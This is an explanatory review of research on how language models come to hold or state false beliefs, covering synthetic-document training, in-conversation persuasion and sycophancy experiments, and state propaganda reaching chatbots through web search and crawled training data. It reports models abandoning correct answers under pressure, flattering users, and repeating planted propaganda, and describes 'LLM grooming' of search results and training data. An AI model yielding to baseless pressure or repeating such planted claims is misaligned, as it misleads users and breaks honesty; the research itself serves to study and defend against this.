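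A coherent falsehood may be harder to detect after training, because if the model has accepted it, the model's written answers match its multiple-choice probabilities. If the model states the falsehood without believing it, the two differ, and a developer can measure the mismatch.

The results from Graham and colleagues also count against treating coherence as protection. One of their datasets gave accurate food safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The advice contained nothing false for the model to disbelieve, yet after training, the model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A mismatch between statement and belief can therefore be one cause of bad conduct, but not the only one.

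Training on synthetic documents also has side effects. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an AI with an unusual hidden behaviour, such as promoting itself. As intended, the models came to treat the invented companies and products in the documents as real. But they also became more willing to believe other fictions, an effect the team calls reality drift. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%, and its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The model's preferences between pairs of items also became much less definite.

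Most of this damage seems to come from altering a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the model as it was before post-training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished version. With five false claims, this made belief slightly weaker (82 out of 100, compared with 93) but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things. A falsehood that enters during pretraining might therefore leave fewer symptoms than these fine-tuning experiments suggest.

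It is still unknown whether full-scale synthetic documents cause less emergent misalignment than bare assertions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic documents, and Nutter and colleagues measured other kinds of damage.

### Removing a trained-in belief

Permanently removing a trained-in belief requires changing the weights. Churina and colleagues tested a temporary repair. They ran a clean copy of the model on the same question, copied its activations from one layer into the poisoned model, and let the poisoned model finish the calculation. At best, this restored the preference for the right answer in 56.8% of the flipped cases. The repair helped less when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. The method also requires a clean copy of the model, which a developer could use instead.

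Further training is the more practical remedy, but it carries the same risks as training the falsehood in. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell a correction that contradicts what it has learned from a falsehood. A model trained to repeat the correction without accepting it may state something it represents as false, which they associate with misalignment. They recommend checking whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it. Their results suggest that a correction should come with an explanation of what follows from it, and Nutter and colleagues' results suggest making the correction before post-training where possible.

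The developer also has to know there is something to correct. In *Believe It or Not*, asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted claim, probably because the synthetic documents so often described it as surprising. The same question would be less likely to expose propaganda that presents its claims as common knowledge.

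## Persuading a model within a conversation

Training a false claim into a model usually takes thousands of documents, but a single message in a conversation can change the model's answer without changing its weights. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found that when a persuasive text makes a model abandon a right answer, the text redirects a small number of middle-layer attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, without disrupting the whole network.

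### Context as evidence

One theory treats the context as evidence and the model as a learner that follows Bayes' rule. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

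log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

For a language model, the prior comes from training and the evidence comes from the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how well this describes real models. They filled the context with up to 128 sample exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a person with a certain trait would, such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. Their formula for the log-odds that the model adopts a trait *c*, given a context *x* with *N* examples, is

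log *o*(*c*|*x*) = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

Here *b* is the log prior odds, *γ* sets how much the examples count, and *α* makes each further example count for less. The term *a* · *m* represents steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's activations with strength *m*. In an ordinary conversation, *m* is zero.

Suppose *b* is −4, which corresponds to a prior probability of 1.8%, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. The log-odds are then −4 + √*N*. After 4 examples they reach −2, a probability of 12%. After 9 examples the probability is 27%, after 16 it is 50%, and after 36 it is 88%. The halfway point is at

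*N*\* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)) = 4² = 16.

If *b* were −6, the model would need 36 examples to get halfway. Someone who tested it with only four examples would think it almost immune to persuasion.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula did as well on a 70-billion-weight version, which adopted the traits after only a few examples. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and trait, and predicted averages over 100 random sets of examples, which smooth out differences between individual conversations. The examples also never conflicted with one another. The results are therefore good evidence about how consistent examples add up, but weaker evidence about how a model responds to an argument.

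A model's prior also seems to affect how easily arguments persuade it. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), the two most easily persuaded models changed their decisions in almost half of the ambiguous moral dilemmas. When the right choice was clear, persuasion mostly failed.

### Pressure without evidence

The formula's constants come from the model's behaviour, so the formula could fit a model swayed by something irrelevant just as well. It therefore doesn't show what ought to count as evidence. If one person says five times that Tennick Bridge is unsafe, a careful listener learns little after the first time. Flattery and hurt feelings shouldn't count at all, and a claim to be the chief engineer should count only as far as it is likely to be true.

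Models often respond to personal appeals even when these contain no new evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first defended the view that the Earth is round. The user offered no new evidence but turned the disagreement into a matter of personal trust. The model then declared the Earth flat, adding, "There is nothing left to hide behind." This reads at least as much like role-play as like a change of mind.

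*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared language models with an explicit Bayesian network, which uses Bayes' rule to calculate how a change in one belief should affect others. When the language models played the targets of persuasion, they overreacted to trivial arguments, while the network resisted them. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that models are also susceptible to the style in which misinformation is presented.

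Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards the user's position, whether or not that position is right. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) cites an evaluation that found sycophancy in 58% of cases. Sycophancy comes partly from post-training. People also use persuasion to get models to break their own rules.

### The flat Earth experiments

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, ran an early experiment on persuasion over several turns, and later researchers have reused its design. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly, told it that a false answer was right, and then argued for that answer over up to four turns. Each message either repeated the claim or made an appeal, written by GPT-4, to logic, the speaker's credentials or emotion.

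GPT-4 abandoned the right answer on 20.7% of the questions, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, logical appeals worked best in 15, appeals to credentials in 5 and emotional appeals in none. The logic was invented but looked like evidence, and these models responded to it more than to open pressure.

After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again and left this exchange out of the conversation history. This hidden check was important because ChatGPT often agreed with the user in its reply but still chose the right answer when checked. This happened at least once in a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, depending on the question set. Xu and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for this kind of agreement, and found that it often came shortly before the model gave up the right answer altogether. They stopped trying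 to persuade the model after its first wrong answer in a check, so the figures don't show how often it would have changed back.

### Source, message and receiver

Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure with six models and 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and whether a post is hateful. They varied three parts of the exchange. The source could be a member of the model's own group or a supervisor, the message could be polite or full of statistics, and the receiving model could be instructed to have low self-esteem or a degree of confirmation bias. They ran hidden checks after each of four persuasive turns, then an open check as a fifth step.

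The table shows robustness without any of these variations. Robustness is the percentage of questions on which persuasion had not changed a right answer to a wrong one after four turns.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
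| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Five of the six models were weakest on medicine. They may have been less sure of the answers to begin with. The team kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but the other models might have been much less certain about them.

Larger models were not consistently harder to persuade. The smallest model gave way quickly, with 82.5% of its changes coming after the first persuasive message, but the 7-billion-weight Qwen resisted better on average than the version ten times larger. This conflicts with research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive post-training may have made the larger Qwen more agreeable, though they did not test this.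 They also tested no frontier models, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current ones.

The same tactic could make one model easier to persuade and another harder. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3 70B's robustness on general knowledge from 45.3% to 31.6%, but raised Mistral's from 8.9% to 27.4%. Polite wording made the smallest Llama more robust. Low self-esteem instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness in all three subjects, by 19 points on average. Testing one model with one style of argument is therefore a poor way to judge how easily models in general are persuaded.

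People who repeatedly state an opinion tend to hold it more firmly, so Huang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 along with each answer. This reduced average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5 7B's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, but Mistral became much harder to persuade on general knowledge and medicine. The researchers suggest that the request may bring out hidden uncertainty, or that writing a rating may interfere with keeping the answer.

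The scores might still be useful as a warning, because when a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually started at about 4.2 and fallen turn by turn. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* found instead that, inside models, successful persuasion caused a sharp jump from the right answer to the wrong one without a gradual loss of confidence. Both findings can be true, because a model's written score need not match its activations, and averaging many sudden changes produces a smooth curve.

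### Models persuading one another

In the experiments by Xu and by Huang, the persuasive messages were written in advance. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) instead used a second model to persuade the target model, so the persuader could answer objections. The models discussed 961 debatable claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. The target rated its agreement from 1 to 5 at each of its turns, and the persuader had up to four attempts.

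The score for a conversation is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.67, and one that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1, because it has moved as far as it can in the opposite direction.

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most effective persuaders. Most of the effect came from the first two attempts, and most models argued better for claims they agreed with. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much harder than the other models to persuade of falsehoods, but they changed their views more readily on matters of opinion. This is roughly desirable, since there is more room for reasonable disagreement about lab-grown meat than about whether Canada is part of the UK.

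When the researchers restated the claim and asked for a final decision, the targets' agreement with false claims dropped. Bozdag and colleagues found that some targets had convinced their persuaders that the claim was false. These targets then agreed with the persuader's new position, so their ratings rose even though they had never accepted the false claim. Without the final question, these conversations would have looked like successful persuasion.

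### Drift without a persuader

A model's answers can change even when nobody in the conversation is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or research political topics on the web. The reading included *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a set of conservative policy proposals, and Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom*. The researchers recorded whether each model supported or opposed positions on 51 subjects, such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics, before and after the reading or research.

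After the reading, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the questions, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Web research had less effect, changing between 1.7% and 10.8% of positions depending on the model. Geng and colleagues think this is because research software gives the model short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. The books' writers wanted to persuade their readers, and a web page may also have been written to persuade a model that finds it in a search.

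These percentages count every change, including those that cancel out. After GPT-5 read conservative material, its answers moved a net of only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions, and after it read progressive material, they moved 1.4 points the other way. The models started out leaning progressive, which left more room to move right.

To find out whether particular arguments were responsible, the team removed the sentences most closely related to each question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts. It still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed, which suggests that the general tone of a text can be enough. But it also changed 90% after reading only those 200 sentences, so either they or the rest of the text were enough in this case. For DeepSeek V3.1, removing the sentences reduced the share of changed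 answers from 16.7% to 6.7%.

The team also had models argue with each other for ten rounds, about moral dilemmas and about requests that one would accept and the other refuse. In open debate, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model relied on presenting information, GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7%. Changing position was not always a sign of gullibility, because Claude often refused a request and convinced the other model that it was harmful. Holding firm against Claude in those cases would have been less safe.

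### A changed answer and a changed belief

A model may change its answer because of noise, politeness, role-play or a real change in what it will act on. Bozdag and colleagues found noise when they asked models to rate the same claims repeatedly, with no persuasion in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rating recorded at the start of a conversation matched its most common rating only 16% of the time, compared with 75% for Llama 3.3 70B. A one-point change in the smaller model's rating is therefore weak evidence of persuasion.

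Xu's hidden check removes some of the polite agreement, since the model has to give a plain answer to a plain question. But the persuasive messages are still in the context, and a model that is playing along may continue to do so. Bozdag and colleagues went a little further and had the targets choose from several answers to the factual question. Depending on the model, the target picked the false answer and also reported agreeing with it in 64% to 78% of cases. This rules out some empty agreement, but the question is still about the same fact, in another form.

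Geng and colleagues tested whether a model's new position affected what it did. They had the model choose from a set of software tools, where each choice implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. After debates, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases, less often than it changed its stated position. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice in 40.0% of cases, far more often than it changed its stated position. During persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation got longer. A developer who only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss much of the change.

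These are overall rates, so they don't show that a model acted differently on the same subjects it had changed its mind about. A stricter test would check whether a change in one belief also changes the model's other beliefs and actions that depend on it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* calls a belief central if many other beliefs depend on it, as beliefs about time zones and navigation depend on the shape of the Earth. If a model says the Earth is flat but then plans a flight over the Arctic as the shortest route, it has changed its answer but little of what depends on it.

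How long the changes last is also unknown. Geng and colleagues measured them immediately after the reading or debate, and call for later work on whether they fade. Huang and colleagues studied only a single session. Researchers could test persistence by persuading a model, giving it an hour of unrelated work in the same context, and then setting a task that depends on the belief without mentioning it. They could then repeat the task in a new session that contains only the model's saved notes.

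*Believe It or Not* found that models gave up claims from their instructions more easily than claims they had been trained on. So if one speaker persuades a model of something during a conversation, the next speaker may be able to reverse it, whether that corrects the model or misleads it.

### Gullibility and stubbornness

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Xu and colleagues added a reminder that the user might be malicious and that the model should check what it remembers before replying, and ChatGPT abandoned far fewer correct answers. Huang and colleagues compared a similar instruction with adversarial fine-tuning, in which they trained each model to recognise persuasion tactics using 400 cases where persuasion had worked. The table gives robustness averaged over the subjects and kinds of persuasion, in the version of the test without confidence scores.

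| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning was slightly better than the instruction for three models and worse for the other three. The two Llama models learned almost nothing from their own failures. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the rest with a method that adjusts fewer weights, which may explain part of the difference.

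Every persuasive message in the test argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored everything the user said would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% is therefore not enough to show that the problem is solved. Huang and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned models could still answer most of the questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether they would accept a valid correction. Models need correcting because their training data has a cutoff and contains mistakes, and because users often have information about their own situation that no model could have.

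A small calculation shows why the balance is hard to get right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user disputes every answer, so that the user is wrong whenever the model is right. If the model never yields, it stays at 80%. If it always yields, it ends at 20%. If it yields to 10% of the bad challenges and 70% of the good ones, it ends at

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, or 86%.

With these numbers, yielding helps only if the model is more than four times as likely to accept a good challenge as a bad one. The more accurate the model is, the higher this ratio has to be, and the better a model does on a test by never yielding. But if users speak up only when the model is wrong, a model that always yields gets everything right, so no fixed level of firmness suits both these users and those who also challenge correct answers.

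Persuasion-balanced training, a method from 2024, aims to teach models to resist wrong suggestions and accept correct ones by training them on examples of both. One question asks which singer recorded three James Bond themes. A model that has correctly answered Shirley Bassey should keep its answer when someone suggests Paul McCartney, while a model that has guessed Elton John should accept the correction. Models trained only to resist did badly at accepting corrections, and those trained only to accept did badly at resisting wrong suggestions. The method also helped when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question. Without the training, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first, but with it, the stronger model consistently improved the weaker one's performance.

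Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, have since built a test that scores both abilities, using misleading and corrective persuasion on exam questions and on safety. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of the exam questions correctly. A model that resists persuasion well on easy facts, as GPT-4o did in Bozdag's experiments, evidently may not resist it on hard ones.

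Balanced training works best where the model has partly learned the answer. The person who corrects Elton John to Shirley Bassey gives only a name, without evidence, and the model has to recognise the name as right. It can't do this with a claim that Tennick Bridge closed this morning, because its weights contain no relevant information. In that case, it has to judge the source or look the claim up.

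## Propaganda reached through web search

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, it draws on the pages it finds. Anyone can publish such a page, and it can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, without passing the filters that protect training data. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes repeat state propaganda this way, but disagree about how often this happens and whether governments are responsible.

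### From a question to an answer

The model first turns the user's question into search queries. For "Why did the council close Tennick Bridge?" it might search for the closure and for recent inspections. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, run several related searches and combine what they find, as Google explained in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). If the question contains an unusual name or detail that propagandists made up, the query may match only their pages.

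A search engine then ranks the matching pages. One common method turns the query and each page into embeddings and picks the pages closest to the query. Closeness depends on what a page is about, not whether it is true, so a page saying that the bridge collapsed ranks about as well as one saying that it didn't. Web search engines also weigh a site's reputation, but someone who runs many sites may still hold several of the top results. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) describes a Russian operation whose material reached chatbots through 437 different links, which made one source look like many.

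Finally, the model reads the pages or excerpts and writes an answer. It may detect that every report comes from the same ministry, or that a claim contradicts what it learned in training, but it may also repeat the claim without comment. To spread its claim, a planted page therefore has to match the query, rank high enough for the model to read it, and avoid being discounted by the model.

The links under an answer don't fully show how web search shaped it. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. NPR cites a study that found about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

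### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. A search still returns results, but poor pages rank at the top because there are few better ones. Invented events are often data voids, since journalists rarely report that something did not happen.

GDI reports that Russian state-aligned sites falsely claimed Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and that no mainstream outlet had covered the claim. GDI asked Mistral Large about the village eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence for the claim, and others stated as fact that Russia controlled Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

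When reliable information is missing in one language, a chatbot may find it in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. He said chatbots found the page and summarised it for him in English.

### The Pravda network

The dispute over deliberate manipulation centres on Pravda, a network of websites that repost pro-Kremlin material in many languages. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites. Its researchers sampled ten, which published an average of 213.4 new articles each in 48 hours, and estimated that the whole network published more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sampled articles. It may well be too low because the sample missed some of the busiest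 sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The sites also have no search function and scroll badly, so the American Sunlight Project suspected they were meant for machines. It called this "LLM grooming", or publishing in bulk so that language models pick up the content. It also considered other explanations, such as saturating the internet or making claims seem true by repeating them in many places. Bad design is weak evidence of grooming, since a cheap automated site is likely to be unpleasant to use whether it is meant for people or machines.

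A week later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a more alarming report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. The report also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI."

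The chatbots in the test repeated stories found on Pravda sites, but they may have found them elsewhere. The network publishes nothing original, so the same stories were also on the Russian news sites and Telegram channels it copies.

### The data-void reply

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) responded to NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They criticised the company for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own test used 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known claims (such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine), and five were about details found only in Pravda stories. They asked four chatbots each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416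 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 20 responded to the five narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's questions, and none to the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

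Of the four chatbots, Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, so most of the false answers had no visible connection to the network.

This is good evidence that people asking ordinary questions rarely encountered Pravda's claims in April 2025, although 13 questions in English on a single day are a small sample. It is weaker evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues assume that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of questions, but a bulk publisher should succeed first on topics nobody else has written about. A data void explains why a chatbot uses a Pravda page, but someone still had to publish that page. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they think Pravda does not, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. *AI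 and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) treats these gaps as something propagandists exploit, which makes grooming and data voids compatible explanations.

The investigative journalism organisation OCCRP has since published leaked files about Russia's Social Design Agency that provide evidence of intent. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) says the files describe a plan for tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly in the hope of shaping language models' answers. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* also mentions imitations of Wikipedia and fake think tanks. The plan is not evidence that the effort succeeded, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

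Pravda's pages may also enter models through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English-language articles in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these articles, because the training data of the large open model it used ended in December 2023. That model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, so presence in the archive is a poor guide to what a model learns.

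### How the questions shape the rate

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 recent false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each claim, they asked one neutral question and one leading question that assumed the claim was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot rejected the premise of that question.

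On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to open correctly, analyse the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes answers that were partly right.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries above the results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they covered.

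The 2026 result looks much better than NewsGuard's 48.2% from 2025, but the two tests used different claims, chatbots and scoring. Hovhannisyan and colleagues at the Armenian news outlet CivilNet showed that the kind of request also matters. They tested four free chatbots on seven false or manipulative claims about Armenia in three languages and collected 504 answers.

| Request | Answers containing direct propaganda |
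|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.2% |
| Leading question | 4.2% |
| Instruction to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for the claim | 53.3% |

The average across the three kinds of prompt is about 22%, which is not close to the rate for any one of them. The role-playing requests test whether a chatbot will write propaganda on demand, which is weak evidence of whether it misleads someone who wants to know the truth. Chatbots did slightly better on leading questions than on neutral ones, perhaps because a false premise is easy to spot, but the difference is about five answers and could be due to chance.

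The choice of claims had an even larger effect. Of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 concerned the claim that internationally known artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. This claim had spread through fake videos of rock musicians. Chatbots affirmed it in 11 of 24 answers (46%), but gave only one wrong answer in about 144 on the other six claims combined. The artist claim is unusually hard to refute, because a single genuine remark would make it true. The journalists found no such criticism by the artists the chatbots named. The chatbots may have invented some of those names rather than retrieved them.

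NPR's test was only in English, but NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods in both Mandarin and English. It concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to encounter such claims.

The "fail rate" in NewsGuard (2025) can mislead because it counts non-answers as well as false answers. The 40% rate for June 2025 was made up of 28.5% false answers and 11.5% non-answers. A chatbot that declines to answer about a story it cannot confirm is unhelpful, but it does not spread the story.

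### Citing, repeating and endorsing

The highest reported rates of propaganda often come from counting citations. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that state-aligned sources appeared in 57% of answers about global conflicts in a test by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* gives lower figures from the group Forum AI, which found state-controlled foreign media in about 15% of all answers and 35% of those on foreign policy. In one case, Claude cited China's *Global Times* on what form of government the United States has, which is an odd choice of source, though the answer may still have been correct.

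Chatbots' citations give people a way to reach outlets that governments have tried to block. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation that found most chatbots gave users content from EU-sanctioned Russian state media.

An answer can also lend a source undeserved credibility by citing it, even without endorsing it. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim. About a third of these presented the matter as one of conflicting reports, and only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

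GDI distinguished between repeating a claim and presenting it as true. It built questions from known data voids, where reliable pages are missing, and analysed 128 answers from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These rates are far above the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues, as one would expect from questions chosen to target data voids.

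In research led by Miller, the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was sanctioned, and 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. The five models included two small ones, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, although Miller calls the five "frontier" systems. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired the model Demos tested, which only developers could use.

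Where a warning appears in an answer also matters. Meta AI wrongly told NPR's testers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

### When state media fill the search results

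State media can reach a chatbot without secret networks because their articles are usually free to read. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the web these outlets supply. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages. About half are repeat copies from different crawls.

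State media make up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Among those state media pages, the share from outlets that a government controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump happened mostly because independent public broadcasters began blocking crawlers, not because there was more propaganda. These figures use 2025 judgements of which outlets a government controls for every year, and with 2022 judgements the share rises from 33% to 82%.

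State media supply a much larger share of pages in some languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. About three fifths of these state media pages come from controlled outlets, so the controlled share of Uyghur text is roughly 10%. The 2025 list also classes the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, so the label isn't limited to outlets of authoritarian governments.

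Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a model retrieves only state media. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved. In one version, the model received articles only from the country whose language matched the question. In another, it received articles from a pool covering all the claimants. The team compared the answers with a key based on Wikipedia.

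Retrieving from state media reduced agreement with the answer key in 8 of 16 combinations of model and retrieval method, increased it in 2 and made little difference in 6. Retrieving from Wikipedia increased agreement in seven of eight cases, but the comparison favors Wikipedia because the answer key also came from it.

When models read articles from a single country, their answers differed more between languages. The effect was strongest with that country's English-language articles, which mostly address foreigners. For two models, accuracy then differed by more than a factor of two between the language of the country in control and those of its rivals. The effect may be stronger with these articles because they are more partisan or because models are more easily swayed in English, but the experiment can't distinguish the two.

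Pooling the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with the key. Giving a model both sides' propaganda evidently does not lead it to the truth. The four models date from 2024. An ordinary search would also find other kinds of pages, so these results apply best to data voids.

### Ranking sources and checking answers

The simplest defence is to keep known propaganda sites out of the search results. DFRLab considers this an advantage of retrieval over training, since a developer can block a website at once. GDI tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites. Without the blocklist, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but blocking a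 site does not remove copies of its claims from other sites.

A gentler method is to rank reliable sources higher. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that ranking might help. But data voids could also explain this, because they leave a model with both worse sources and a harder question. Ranking also can't help when no reliable page exists. In that case, the best answer is like the one about Volnoye, where Claude named the only source and said that nobody independent had confirmed it. To do this well, the system has to count a story's separate origins rather than the pages that carry it.

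Users can also ask the chatbot to check its work. Caulfield recommends asking it to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. In his experience the second answer is usually better, though this has not been measured. Simply telling a model that it is wrong is different, and often makes it give up correct answers.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models were unreliable on their own but did better when given selected evidence. Someone has to collect that evidence first, so this method offers little protection on the day a false story appears.

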